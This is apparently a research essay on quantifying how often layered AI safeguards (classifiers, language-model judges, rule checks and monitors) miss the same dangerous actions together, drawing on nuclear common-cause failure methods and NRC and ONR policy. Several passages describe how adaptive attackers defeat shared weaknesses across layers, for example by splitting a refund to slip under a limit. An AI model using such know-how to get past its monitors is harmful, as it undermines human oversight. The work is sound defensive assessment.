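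Industrial values for the common-cause factor are far too low for pairs of judges. With the checklist's maximum of 10%, the joint miss rate would be 2.0% for Haiku and Opus, but the measured rate is 5.2%. For Opus and Sonnet, it would be 2.5%, but the measured rate is 8.8%.

The shares are also uncertain because they come from few misses. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 62% for Haiku and Opus, and about 5% to 23% for the rules and Opus. The second interval is consistent with a real shared cause that was too rare to show up.

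### Carrying a factor to another stack

A factor saves work only if an assessor can measure it on one stack and use it on another. Yang's results rule out a single value for all AI safeguards, since the factor ranges from 0 to 0.83 across the pairs in the table on the same actions. An assessor would need at least one factor for pairs of language models and another for a language model paired with rules.

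Some evidence suggests that such categories persist when the model version changes. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, mainly because an older Sonnet was answering, while Opus missed 72 instead of 59. The correlations between judges' misses changed much less. With escalations to a human counted as misses, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 in the original test and from 0.34 to 0.58 in the repeat. An assessor could reasonably expect the next version of a judge to share many of its misses with other judges, but would still have to choose a value from a wide range.

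Factors transfer less well to a different set of attempts. On the 558 command-line snippets from another team, the rule layer missed 431 and the best judge missed 336. At least 209 snippets must therefore have been missed by both, which is 62% of the judge's misses. Much of this overlap is unavoidable at such high miss rates, but Yang found more than chance would produce, so the beta factor of zero from the main test would have been too low here.

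Attackers are a bigger problem. Unlike sand in a pipe with two similar valves, they can search for a weakness that the layers share. Somebody who finds a wording that defeats every layer can use it in every request. For that person's requests, $g$ is 100%, and the bound in *SAGE* allows for all of them getting through. Eslamimehr's threat model includes outsiders who vary their prompts in response to what they see, so $g$ would have to cover the requests they end up sending. A value from a fixed test set doesn't cover those requests, and neither does a beta factor from Yang's tests, which had no adaptive attacker.

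Somebody could write a checklist for AI safeguards instead of borrowing one number. A sensible start would be Eslamimehr's list of what makes layers fail together: shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. The writer would also have to decide how many points each answer deserves, and intuition can mislead. Many engineers would probably give generous credit for buying two judges from different companies, although that did little to reduce the overlap in Yang's tests. Reliable weights would require joint test results from many stacks, including stacks under attack.

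### A borrowed factor or the worst case

Without such results, a borrowed factor is a guess that looks like data. A developer who enters 0.1 can cite an international standard, although the standard's authors were concerned with hardware and never counted a language model's misses. The choice matters a great deal, as the running example shows:

| Beta factor | Origin of the value | Joint miss rate |
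|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | Lowest checklist value for sensors and valves | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | Highest checklist value | 0.57% |
| 0.2 | Fire dampers in the Norwegian study | 1.05% |
| 0.46 | Haiku and Opus | 2.3% |
| 1 | Worst case | 5% |

Each of the four values between the extremes has a published basis, and the highest gives a joint miss rate about 16 times that of the lowest. A developer free to choose among them would have a strong incentive to pick a low one.

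A supporter of common-cause factors can reply that the worst case is also a guess about the overlap, and an extreme one, because it sets the beta factor to 1. None of the pairs in Yang's table reached that value, and for the rules and Opus it overstates the joint miss rate eightfold. An engineer who proposed it for two valves would have to explain why all of their failures should have shared causes when the share in the Norwegian study was 11% to 20%.

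There are good reasons to keep a beta factor of 1 as the starting point for credit, even though the reply is right that the worst case is usually a poor estimate. If the miss rates are correct for the attempts in question, a factor of 1 can't understate the joint miss rate, while a borrowed value of 0.1 could overstate or understate it. The developer also can't adjust a value of 1 to get a better result.

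A borrowed factor is easier to defend when it reduces the credit a developer claims. Dung and Mai's ten techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent. With a beta factor of only 0.01, they would do so about once in a thousand, ten million times as often. The first figure is therefore not credible, even if the factor isn't known precisely. An assessor could require every developer who argues for independence to allow for shared causes, and still refuse to let a developer use the same borrowed factor to avoid assuming the worst case.

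## Can a prior over dependence replace a fixed assumption?

An assessor who assumes independence, a beta factor of 0.1 or worst-case dependence is assuming a single value for how much the layers' misses overlap. A Bayesian assessor would instead give the overlap a probability distribution (the prior) and revise that distribution as joint test results come in. The assessor could then use what engineers know about the layers without claiming to know the exact overlap.

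A prior over dependence works well once a developer has tested the whole stack a few hundred times. Before that, the credit depends mostly on the choice of prior.

### Spreading the probability

In the running example, the joint miss rate is 0.1% under independence and 5% under worst-case dependence. Let $w$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that places the true rate $q$ somewhere between them:

$$q = (1-w)\times 0.1\% + w\times 5\%.$$

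An assessor who has no idea where $w$ lies might use a uniform prior. One who expects little overlap might use a Beta(1,9) prior, which has a mean of 0.1. A third might think there is a 90% chance that the layers are independent and a 10% chance that they overlap completely.

| Prior on $w$ | Mean joint miss rate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.55% | 4.8% |
| Beta(1,9) | 0.59% | 1.5% |
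| 90% on independence, 10% on the worst case | 0.59% | 5% |

The probability that the next attempt gets through is the mean of $q$ under the prior. The last two assessors both expect 59 successes in 10,000 attempts, so they would agree about any decision that depends only on expected harm.

A developer who wants to state a rate that the stack has a 95% chance of meeting needs the 95th percentile, which is 1.5% under one prior and 5% under the other. With a 10% chance of complete overlap, the mean is only 0.59%, but the developer can't claim any rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

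All three priors rule out rates below 0.1%, although layers with different weaknesses can do better than independence. That is a cautious simplification.

### How many joint trials it takes

Srivastava's trial counts for a single failure rate also apply to a whole stack. If nothing gets past all three layers in 59 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 5%, because a stack with that rate would produce no misses in 59 trials slightly less than 5% of the time. But the worst-case default already gave 5% from the separate miss rates, so 59 trials without a miss don't justify extra credit on their own. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 such trials, and lowering it to the 0.1% that a developer could have claimed by assuming independence, without any joint testing, takes 2,995.

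An assessor with a prior can give some credit earlier:

| Clean joint trials | 95% upper bound from the trials alone | Mean with the uniform prior | Mean with the Beta(1,9) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.55% | 0.59% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.43% | 0.31% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

After 59 trials, one assessor's estimate is still three times the other's. After 2,995 they agree. (Their estimate is then above the bound from the trials only because both priors exclude anything below 0.1%.)

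These counts assume that no joint miss occurs. With one joint miss, the developer needs 473 trials to support 1%. Even a good stack may fail the stricter test. If its true joint miss rate were 0.5%, it would complete 299 trials without a joint miss only 22% of the time. A developer therefore has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until a run had no joint misses.

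The developer in the running example can get its joint results with little extra testing by running the output classifier's 50 misses through the other two layers. If those layers catch all 50, there were no joint misses in 1,000 trials, and the upper bound falls from 5% to 0.3%.

### A set of priors in place of one

Analysts of nuclear equipment face the same shortage of joint data when they estimate alpha factors, the shares of failure events that disable one component, two components and so on. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, explain the standard method, which uses a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over shares that add up to 1. The analyst chooses an expected share $t_j$ of events that disable exactly $j$ components, and a learning parameter $s$. After $N$ events, of which $n_j$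 disabled $j$ components, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_j] = \frac{n_j + s\,t_j}{N+s}.$$

The prior thus works like $s$ imaginary events added to the $N$ real ones.

Their example has four redundant components and 36 failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, two failed in the remaining one, and three or four never failed together. An analyst who had expected 0.5% of events to disable all four, with $s=10$, would now estimate 0.11%. An analyst who had expected equal shares of events to disable one, two, three and four components, with $s=4$, would estimate 2.5% from the same data, which is 23 times as much. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming". The estimates vary most for events that nobody has yet seen, and in a redundant system those events cause the damage.

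Troffaes and colleagues respond by using a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest estimates. The analyst gives a range for each expected share and for $s$. The upper end for $s$ is the number of single-component failures in a row that the analyst judges would halve the highest estimate for multiple failures. The lower end is the number of multiple failures that would halve the lowest estimate for single ones. Troffaes and colleagues consider 10 reasonable for the upper end and 1 for the lower. They had also tried a common fixed value, $s=2$, but the estimate for four failures at once then fell from 0.5% to below 0.03% after only 36 events, which they thought much too fast.

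If the prior puts the expected share of events that disable all four components between 0 and 0.5%, the 36 events narrow that range to between 0 and 0.11%. If the next 154 events also disabled fewer than four components, the upper end would fall to 0.025%. But if four of the original 36 events had disabled all four components, the range would have widened, running from 8.7% to 10.8%, because the data would contradict the prior and analysts who held different values of $s$ would disagree about how far to abandon it.

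The same method can start from the worst case in a safeguard stack. An assessor who doesn't know what share of the output classifier's misses also get past the other two layers can allow any expected share from 0 to 100%. The expected joint miss rate is then between 0 and 5%, the same range that the separate miss rates allow. Suppose the developer then runs 50 of those misses through the other layers, and five get past both. With $s=10$, the estimated share is between 5/60 and 15/60, so the expected joint miss rate is between 0.42% and 1.25%. If 50 out of 500 get past both, it is between 0.49% and 0.59%.

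An assessor who credits the upper end therefore starts from the worst-case default and moves away from it at a speed agreed in advance. Choosing the speed still requires judgement, since $s=2$ would have put the upper end at 0.67% after the first 50 misses, but people can debate the value of $s$ before anybody has seen the results. These ranges are for an expected rate, so a claim made with 95% confidence would have to be weaker.

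### Using only beliefs that an assessor can defend

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) take another approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Experts find it hard to describe a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest expected failure probability.

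Before any testing, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is then about 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the system always fails. To support an expected failure probability of even 0.1% this way, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of 0.01%. Bishop and colleagues concede that this approach is too conservative to be useful.

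Testing helps quickly, because a system that always fails would fail its first test. After a clean run, the worst prior places the expert's doubt at an intermediate failure rate, high enough to do harm but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the tests. The expert in the example can claim 0.0573% after 50 clean demands and 0.0504% after 1,000. The figure never falls below 0.05%, because the worst prior assigns no probability to rates below the one the expert named. An expert who also sees some chance that the system has no faults can claim a lower figure, such as 0.019% after 1,000 clean demands if that chance is 50%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the expert specifies more of the prior.

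In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) applied the method to dependence. They had talked to engineers working on a protection system with two channels, either of which could make the plant safe. The engineers put the channels' failure probabilities at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, multiplied them to get 1 in a million, and argued that the caution in these figures would make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had shown this caution to be large enough to offset the optimism of assuming independence.

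In this approach, the assessor gives a single probability, that the channels fail together no more often than independence predicts. This is easier to defend than a probability of exact independence, because exact independence is only one point on a continuous range. If the assessor's doubt about the claim is $d$, the worst prior before testing puts probability $1-d$ on the joint failure probability that independence predicts, and $d$ on a joint failure probability equal to that of the better channel alone.

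For the running example with a doubt of 10%, that is the third prior in the first table, which has a mean of 0.59%. After 59 clean joint trials, the method gives at most 0.17%. The Beta(1,9) prior starts with the same mean but gives 0.49% after the same trials. Under the Beta prior, some overlap beyond chance is certain, and the trials only reduce its likely size. An assessor who is 90% sure that there is no such overlap can dismiss most of the remaining 10% doubt after a clean run. The 0.17% figure is therefore justified only if the 90% confidence is, and that is a strong belief to hold about layers that resemble each other.

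Littlewood and Povyakalo also calculate how much doubt an assessor can have and still accept a claim. To credit the example stack with 0.5% before any joint test, an assessor could have a doubt of at most 8%. After 59 clean trials the limit rises to 45%, so an assessor doesn't have to decide between a doubt of 20% and one of 40%. For two language-model judges, though, the doubt should be well above 45%, given how often their misses coincided in Yang's tests.

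Evidence for any particular level of doubt is hard to find. Littlewood and Povyakalo offer one data point, from Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs. In 139 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the programs failed together no more often than independence predicts. That suggests a doubt of about 14%. But a test with too little data can fail to reject a false hypothesis, as Yang found with rules and judges. Students' radar programs are also a poor guide to classifiers.

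Similar figures for AI safeguards will be hardest to get for the strongest ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the correlation between two safeguards is undefined when one of them blocks everything, so testing with an attack that never gets past a safeguard can't show whether its misses coincide with another's. They call this an open problem. A prior therefore matters most for the strongest safeguards, where data are scarcest.

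The worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another. In the running example, the prior that gives 0.17% after 59 clean trials puts all the doubt at a joint miss rate of about 1.8%. Anyone who reused it for a confidence claim would conclude that the rate is certainly no higher than 1.8%, but a stack with a rate of 4% would pass all 59 trials 9% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that such misuse always leads to unjustified optimism.

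### When one layer may be perfect

Multiplication is justified in one special case. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex channel A, which is certain to fail sometimes, and a "possibly perfect" channel B, which is so simple that it may never fail. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a given demand and $p_B$ the probability that B isn't perfect.

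The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If both probabilities are known, A's failure on this particular demand provides no information about whether B has a flaw somewhere, since B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Hence

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A\,p_B.$$

With two ordinary channels, the assessor would also need to know whether the same demands are difficult for both. That isn't necessary here, because the pessimistic assumption is already that B, if imperfect, fails on every demand that A fails on.

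In practice, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a probability $C$ that some shared flaw defeats everything:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' own average estimates. They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $P_A$ and 1 in 100 for $P_B$, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$, so improving either channel could at best halve the total. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

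No classifier or language-model judge could qualify, because they all have measured miss rates and one observed miss disproves perfection. Some controls on AI agents might qualify, such as Srivastava's example of a check on a company's server that rejects refunds over a limit, whatever the model writes. Suppose a language-model judge misses 10% of improper refunds over the limit, and engineers who have analysed the server check put the chance that it has a flaw at 1%. The bound on the chance that such a refund gets past both is then 0.1%, plus whatever the engineers allow for shared flaws.

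This argument also holds up better than the others against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who learned to fool the judge every time would raise $p_A$ to 1, but the bound would rise only to 1% plus $C$, because a perfect check has no weakness to find. The term for shared flaws then needs more attention, because an attacker could split one large refund into twenty small ones, each under the limit. The check would work as its designers specified, and the full amount would still be paid out.

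### Trials that resemble use

All the calculations from joint trials assume that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and that testers recognise every failure. Bishop and colleagues state both conditions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the Bayesian and imprecise-probability models developed for language models also apply to a specified pattern of use.

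The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts and records no joint miss, but the prompts are ten requests with thirty rewordings each. If all the rewordings of a request always get the same result, the developer has run only ten trials, and the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 26% instead of 1%, which is worse than the worst-case default. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated, like these.

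An adaptive attacker violates the condition. Suppose one in 10,000 possible requests gets past all three layers. A developer who tested 2,995 requests drawn at random would have a 74% chance of seeing no joint miss, and could then claim a joint miss rate below 0.1%. An attacker who found such a request could reuse it and succeed nearly every time. A prior on $w$ does not help, because it gives no probability to any joint miss rate above 5%.

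The developer could count attackers instead of requests, so that each trial is a complete campaign by a skilled team with a set amount of time and money. If 59 teams tried and all failed, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar teams would succeed. But few developers could pay for 59 serious campaigns, and teams that read the same papers and share tools aren't independent. The claim would also cover only attackers with similar skills and budgets, and would expire when somebody published a better method.

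### Does the prior just return what the assessor put in?

Without joint data, the expected joint miss rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. The uniform and Beta(1,9) priors in the first table give rates that differ more than fourfold, and the layers' separate test results give no reason to prefer either prior. A developer free to choose would pick the Beta prior because it gives the lower rate, just as it would pick a low beta factor.

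Bayesians can reply that every fixed assumption is also a prior, but one held with certainty. Assuming independence means being certain that $w=0$, and assuming complete overlap means being certain that $w=1$. Bayes' theorem can't change a probability of 0 or 1, so someone who really held either belief would have to keep it whatever the joint tests showed. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that an assessment made in advance can be badly wrong.

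The reply is a good argument against assuming independence, or using a beta factor copied from a standard and never revisited. It is weaker against the worst-case default, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the layers overlap completely. An assessor can take 0.59% as the best estimate, use it to decide which layer to improve or how many trials to plan, and still refuse to credit anything better than 5% until the trials are done.

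A single prior is therefore a poor replacement for the default, but a set of priors that includes the worst case is a good way to move away from it. Such a set is most useful when a developer has between a few dozen and a few hundred joint results. For example, if an assessor checked 50 of the output classifier's misses and found that five were shared, they could credit the stack with an expected rate of 1.25%. The assessor should fix the set and the learning parameter before seeing the results, and the credit should apply only to attempts like those in the test.

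## What do nuclear regulators accept?

Nuclear regulators have worried since the 1960s that redundant equipment might fail together, and they have had to license reactors without knowing how often that would happen. Their rules vary with the equipment and the country. In the United States, a company that installs digital protection software must consider what would happen if a shared defect disabled every redundant copy, but analysts who model pumps and valves use operating records to estimate how often they fail together. Britain's regulator caps the reliability a company may claim for any one system, however many redundant parts it has.

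### Assuming that every copy of the software fails

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when conditions such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. It has redundant channels so that one broken sensor or circuit can't stop it from acting. But if every channel runs the same program, one mistake in the program can stop them all at once.

In the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), a manual for its own reviewers, the agency explains that digital systems are usually too complex to test fully, so a design defect can survive all the normal checks. An unusual event may then trigger it in every channel. The manual's short name is Branch Technical Position 7-19, and it applies a policy that the agency's ruling Commission first set in July 1993, in a memorandum called SRM-SECY-93-087. The NRC reprinted the policy's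 four points in slides for a public meeting in 2022. In outline:

1. The applicant assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system, to show that it has dealt adequately with common-mode failures (failures of several components in the same way).
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant supposes that the common-mode failure happens too, works out the consequences by best-estimate methods, and shows that the design has enough diversity.
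3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or another one, and document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computer and different from it, so that operators can start critical safety functions themselves.

Suppose the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop, and the reactor should shut down. The applicant assumes that every channel of the digital system fails to respond. If a separate, older circuit would shut the reactor down anyway, or an operator would have time to shut it down by hand, the design may already be acceptable. The applicant may also be able to show by calculation that the consequences would be tolerable without any shutdown. Otherwise, it has to add something, such as an actuation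 system built on different technology. For simple enough designs, the NRC also accepts an argument that the shared failure can't occur.

Nobody has to estimate how likely the shared failure is. According to the NRC, traditional design analysis can't predict its likelihood, but engineers can still work out its effects.

The applicant must assume the worst about the channels but can make realistic assumptions about everything else, such as the reactor's power level and the state of the cooling pumps. This avoids adding one cautious assumption to another. The Commission regarded common-mode failures as "beyond design-basis" events, meaning events that are possible but designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. It therefore changed its staff's proposal to require best-estimate, or realistic, analysis of these failures.

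### Stricter than worst-case dependence, and more lenient

The worst-case default credits a stack with the miss rate of its best layer. The NRC's 1993 policy is stricter about identical channels, because the applicant has to assume that all of them fail, even if each has an excellent record. But it is more lenient about diverse equipment. A backup gets credit for catching what the channels miss once the applicant has documented why the same failure is unlikely to reach it, whereas the worst-case default would give it no such credit until somebody had measured the overlap.

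In the running example, suppose that the two classifiers share a base model and the monitor works in a very different way:

| Assumption | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All three layers miss independently | 0.1% |
| The classifiers' misses overlap completely, and the monitor's are independent of them | 1% |
| All three layers' misses overlap completely | 5% |
| Both classifiers miss everything, and the monitor performs as measured | 20% |

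The 20% figure is the closest equivalent of the NRC's analysis. It shows how much the developer would be relying on the monitor if both classifiers had the same flaw, and isn't an estimate of how often attacks succeed. An assessor would get the 1% figure by treating similar layers as one and multiplying only across dissimilar ones. Supporting that figure takes better evidence than the NRC's wording requires, because a backup that is "unlikely" to share a failure isn't necessarily independent.

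### What the Commission changed in 2023

The industry had long wanted more flexibility. In 2009 the NRC's staff reaffirmed the policy after an industry paper proposed using risk information to avoid installing diverse actuation systems. In August 2022 the NRC's executive director for operations asked the Commission to allow something close to what the industry had proposed (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, SECY-22-0076).

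Under the proposal, an applicant could follow the 1993 method or take a risk-informed approach. For a change to an existing plant, the applicant would calculate how much the shared failure would increase the risk of damage to the reactor core or of a large early release of radioactive material. If the increase was small enough, even a system of high safety significance might not need a diverse automatic backup.

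An applicant could not, though, argue that careful design had made the shared failure improbable and assign it a low probability, because Dorman considered experience insufficient to support such numbers. The calculation would have to use a bounding value, set high enough to cover the uncertainty. Dorman added that current risk models lack the detail to compare digital design techniques. For systems of low safety significance, the staff already accepted a qualitative case that failure was sufficiently unlikely.

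The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022) reviewed the paper for the Commission and called the approach reasonable. The committee's list of digital design principles also included a manual way to start critical shutdown and safety functions without depending on software.

The Commission approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* marks the changes, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, gives the final text. Apart from replacing "shall" with "must" throughout, these were the main differences:

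| Point | Staff's proposal | Approved policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best-estimate methods or a risk-informed approach | Either, or both |
| 3 | The assessment "may" demonstrate that the shared failure is preventable, can be mitigated, or isn't risk significant | The assessment "must" demonstrate this |
| 4 | Separate manual controls for "critical safety functions" | Separate manual controls for "risk-informed critical safety functions", or another approach if the plant's design is commensurately safe |

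The edit to point 3 makes the burden of proof clearer. Both versions require an applicant to provide a diverse means if the failure is risk significant and no other measure has been shown to be adequate. This resembles the worst-case default, except that an applicant who lacks evidence must install equipment instead of accepting a lower figure.

The edit to point 4 loosens the policy. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, had asked for risk information to count under point 4 too. Dorman thought this impractical, since operators without separate controls couldn't start critical functions by hand after a software failure. The Commission nevertheless let applicants propose alternatives. Veil notes that the parts of the 1993 memorandum the new policy didn't change remain in force, including the Commission's decision that the backup displays and controls don't have to be hardwired.

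### A probability of one

The NRC issued Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 in May 2024 to put the new policy into practice. While the revision was in draft, the Nuclear Energy Institute objected that it pushed applicants towards setting the probability of a shared software failure to 1 or another very high value. The institute expected to start from 1 in its own sensitivity analyses, but didn't want the NRC to make that a criterion for approval. It argued that analysts already make cautious assumptions about fires, and that combining these with such a high failure probability could distort the results. It asked the NRC to accept justified best estimates where the assumptions were too cautious.

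The NRC refused to accept best estimates, repeating in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that the available data can't support them. But reviewers may accept a conservative value below 1 if the applicant justifies it, and the staff may consider best estimates if future experience makes them credible.

Suppose a plant needs its protection system once a year on average, and a diverse backup fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the probability of a shared software failure is 1, the backup must handle every event, and the plant loses protection about once in 1,000 years. If the applicant can justify an upper bound of 1 in 100 on that probability, the figure becomes once in 100,000 years, provided the backup's failures are unrelated to the software's.

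The applicant starts from the most pessimistic value and can use a less pessimistic one only with evidence that convinces the reviewer. This is very close to the worst-case default. The NRC's reason for this approach, a lack of data on joint failures, also applies to AI safeguards.

The agency is also wary of measuring diversity by formula. A 2010 NRC report proposes a way to score a system's diversity, but Branch Technical Position 7-19 warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that reviewers shouldn't accept its score as the only justification.

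### Pumps and valves

Regulators treat ordinary equipment differently. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor, with a probability for each. The NRC told the industry that the US standard for these assessments requires a reasonably complete treatment of common-cause failures and of dependencies within and between systems. Analysts quantify common-cause failures with parameters estimated from operating experience, mostly the alpha factors that Schroeder describes.

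With a beta factor of 5%, two similar pumps that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on about one in 20,000. The figure would be one in a million if their failures were independent, and one in 1,000 under worst-case dependence.

Regulators treat hardware differently from software partly because records exist for hardware and partly because the two fail differently. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes simple hardware failures as mostly random, so two are unlikely to coincide without a common cause. A software fault is always present and causes a failure whenever the inputs reach it. Redundant copies may all receive those inputs, so an extra copy gives only a limited improvement that is hard to prove.

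However, the Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that most US risk models leave out common-cause failures that affect more than one system, and the NRC agreed that the standard doesn't require these at the level of detail in question. The models do include known dependencies, such as a shared power supply, but where none is known, leaving out common-cause failures amounts to assuming that the systems fail independently. The NRC was concerned that a digital upgrade could make this assumption worse, because one computer may take over functions that separate systems used to perform.

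### Britain's limits on reliability claims

The British regulator, ONR, limits what an operator may claim. Principle EDR.3 of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) states that claims for common-cause failure "should not be better than one failure per 100 000 demands". ONR judges this to be the best limit that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, an operator may have to use a worse figure, "say 1 per 10 000 or 1 per 1000". A strong case for a better figure is conceivable only in exceptional circumstances.

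ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) defines a cut-off as the greatest reliability that an operator can claim for a single system, regardless of the redundancy or diversity inside it. For any single computer-based safety system, ONR says the lowest probability of failure on demand that an operator can justifiably claim is 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

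Suppose that such a system has several channels, any one of which can shut the reactor down, and that each channel fails on one demand in 100:

| Channels | Independent product | Best claim under the ONR limit | Worst-case dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

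From the third channel on, the product falls below the limit and the operator gets no further credit. If $L$ is the limit and $p_i$ the failure probability of channel $i$, the system's claimed failure probability can't be lower than

$$\max\Bigl(L,\ \prod_i p_i\Bigr).$$

The limit allows much more credit than the worst-case assumption, but it only rules out the most extreme results of multiplying failure rates. With two channels, multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent gives exactly 1 in 10,000, so the limit has no effect. If a tenth of each channel's failures had a shared cause, the two would fail together about once in 900 demands. ONR therefore also requires operators to substantiate their common-cause claims, which means estimating how much the channels' failures overlap.

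Operators can't claim even one failure in 10,000 demands without a good deal of evidence. ONR generally limits claims for computer-based systems to about 3 × 10<sup>-1</sup>, or three failures in ten demands, unless the operator has a robust justification. The justification includes showing that the developers worked to high standards and having an independent team check the finished product. ONR also recommends statistical testing. To support 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the system must pass about 46,000 tests without a failure.

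ONR doesn't use such cautious figures for every purpose. In its guidance on probabilistic safety analysis, ONR says analysts should use best-estimate values wherever possible, although high uncertainty may justify some caution. A best estimate of 1 in 10,000 needs only 50% confidence, which takes about 7,000 tests without a failure. So an operator can use one figure to model the plant's risk and a more cautious one to justify the system.

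ONR also limits the combined credit for weak protections. An operator might claim a small risk reduction from each of several computer-based control systems, none of them built to the standard of a safety system. ONR worries that these claims could add up to an unreasonably large one, since it is hard to tell whether the systems share software faults. The combined probability of failure claimed for them in one fault sequence should be no lower than about 1 × 10<sup>-1</sup>. If three such systems each failed on three demands in ten, multiplying would give 2.7%, ONR would allow about 10%, and worst-case dependence would give 30%. An operator who wants more credit should expect the inspector to consider treating each system as a safety system, with all the evidence that this requires.

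### Going beyond the limit

Some functions need a better figure than any single system can claim. ONR then expects at least two independent safety measures.

Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed protection that would fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. Typically, the primary protection system was assigned a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the secondary system 1 in 10,000, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. The justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple and hardware-based. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thus accepts multiplying failure probabilities in some circumstances, but having two systems is not enough to justify it.

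ONR is much more doubtful about two computer-based systems. It says that whether anyone can show two complex ones to be independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities "remains an open question despite significant research", and it cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's bounds as part of that research. ONR currently expects the second system to be simple hardware. It may accept two computer-based systems as a special case if the operator examines all the relevant scientific issues, reviews precedents, commissions an independent assessment where warranted, and keeps up with new findings.

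For equipment in general, ONR recognises many sources of diversity, including different physical principles, designers, suppliers and maintenance teams. It wants operators to check that apparently different components don't come from the same sub-supplier. It also cites Fukushima as a case where one event disrupted all the safety systems despite their diversity and separation. Diverse equipment helps little if it all depends on the same electrical power.

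ONR's limits are open to revision. The figures in principle EDR.3 come from the 2014 edition, as revised in January 2020, and ONR has since released a new edition for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

### What carries over to AI safeguards

An AI developer could easily copy the NRC's exercise. For each kind of serious harm, it would list the layers that share a base model, training data or supplier, assume that they all miss the attempt, and check which other layers remain. If none remain, the developer depends on a single point of failure, however low the miss rates are. The exercise requires no estimate of overlap, but the developer has to be honest about what the layers share.

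Grouping similar layers might also give better estimates than treating every layer as independent or assuming worst-case dependence. Yang's tests provide a rough check. The best of the four language-model judges missed 8 of 560 dangerous actions, and the rule layer missed 13.4%. If the judges count as one layer and the rules as a second, independent layer, about one action should get past both. Yang found two, so grouping came closer than either alternative.

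The grouping was less accurate when escalations to a human counted as misses. It then predicted seven or eight actions, but the actual number was still two. On the harder set of command-line snippets, it made the more dangerous error of predicting too few shared misses, because the rules and the judges shared more than chance would produce. An assessor could use grouping for a best estimate, but would need joint test results before crediting the stack with that estimate.

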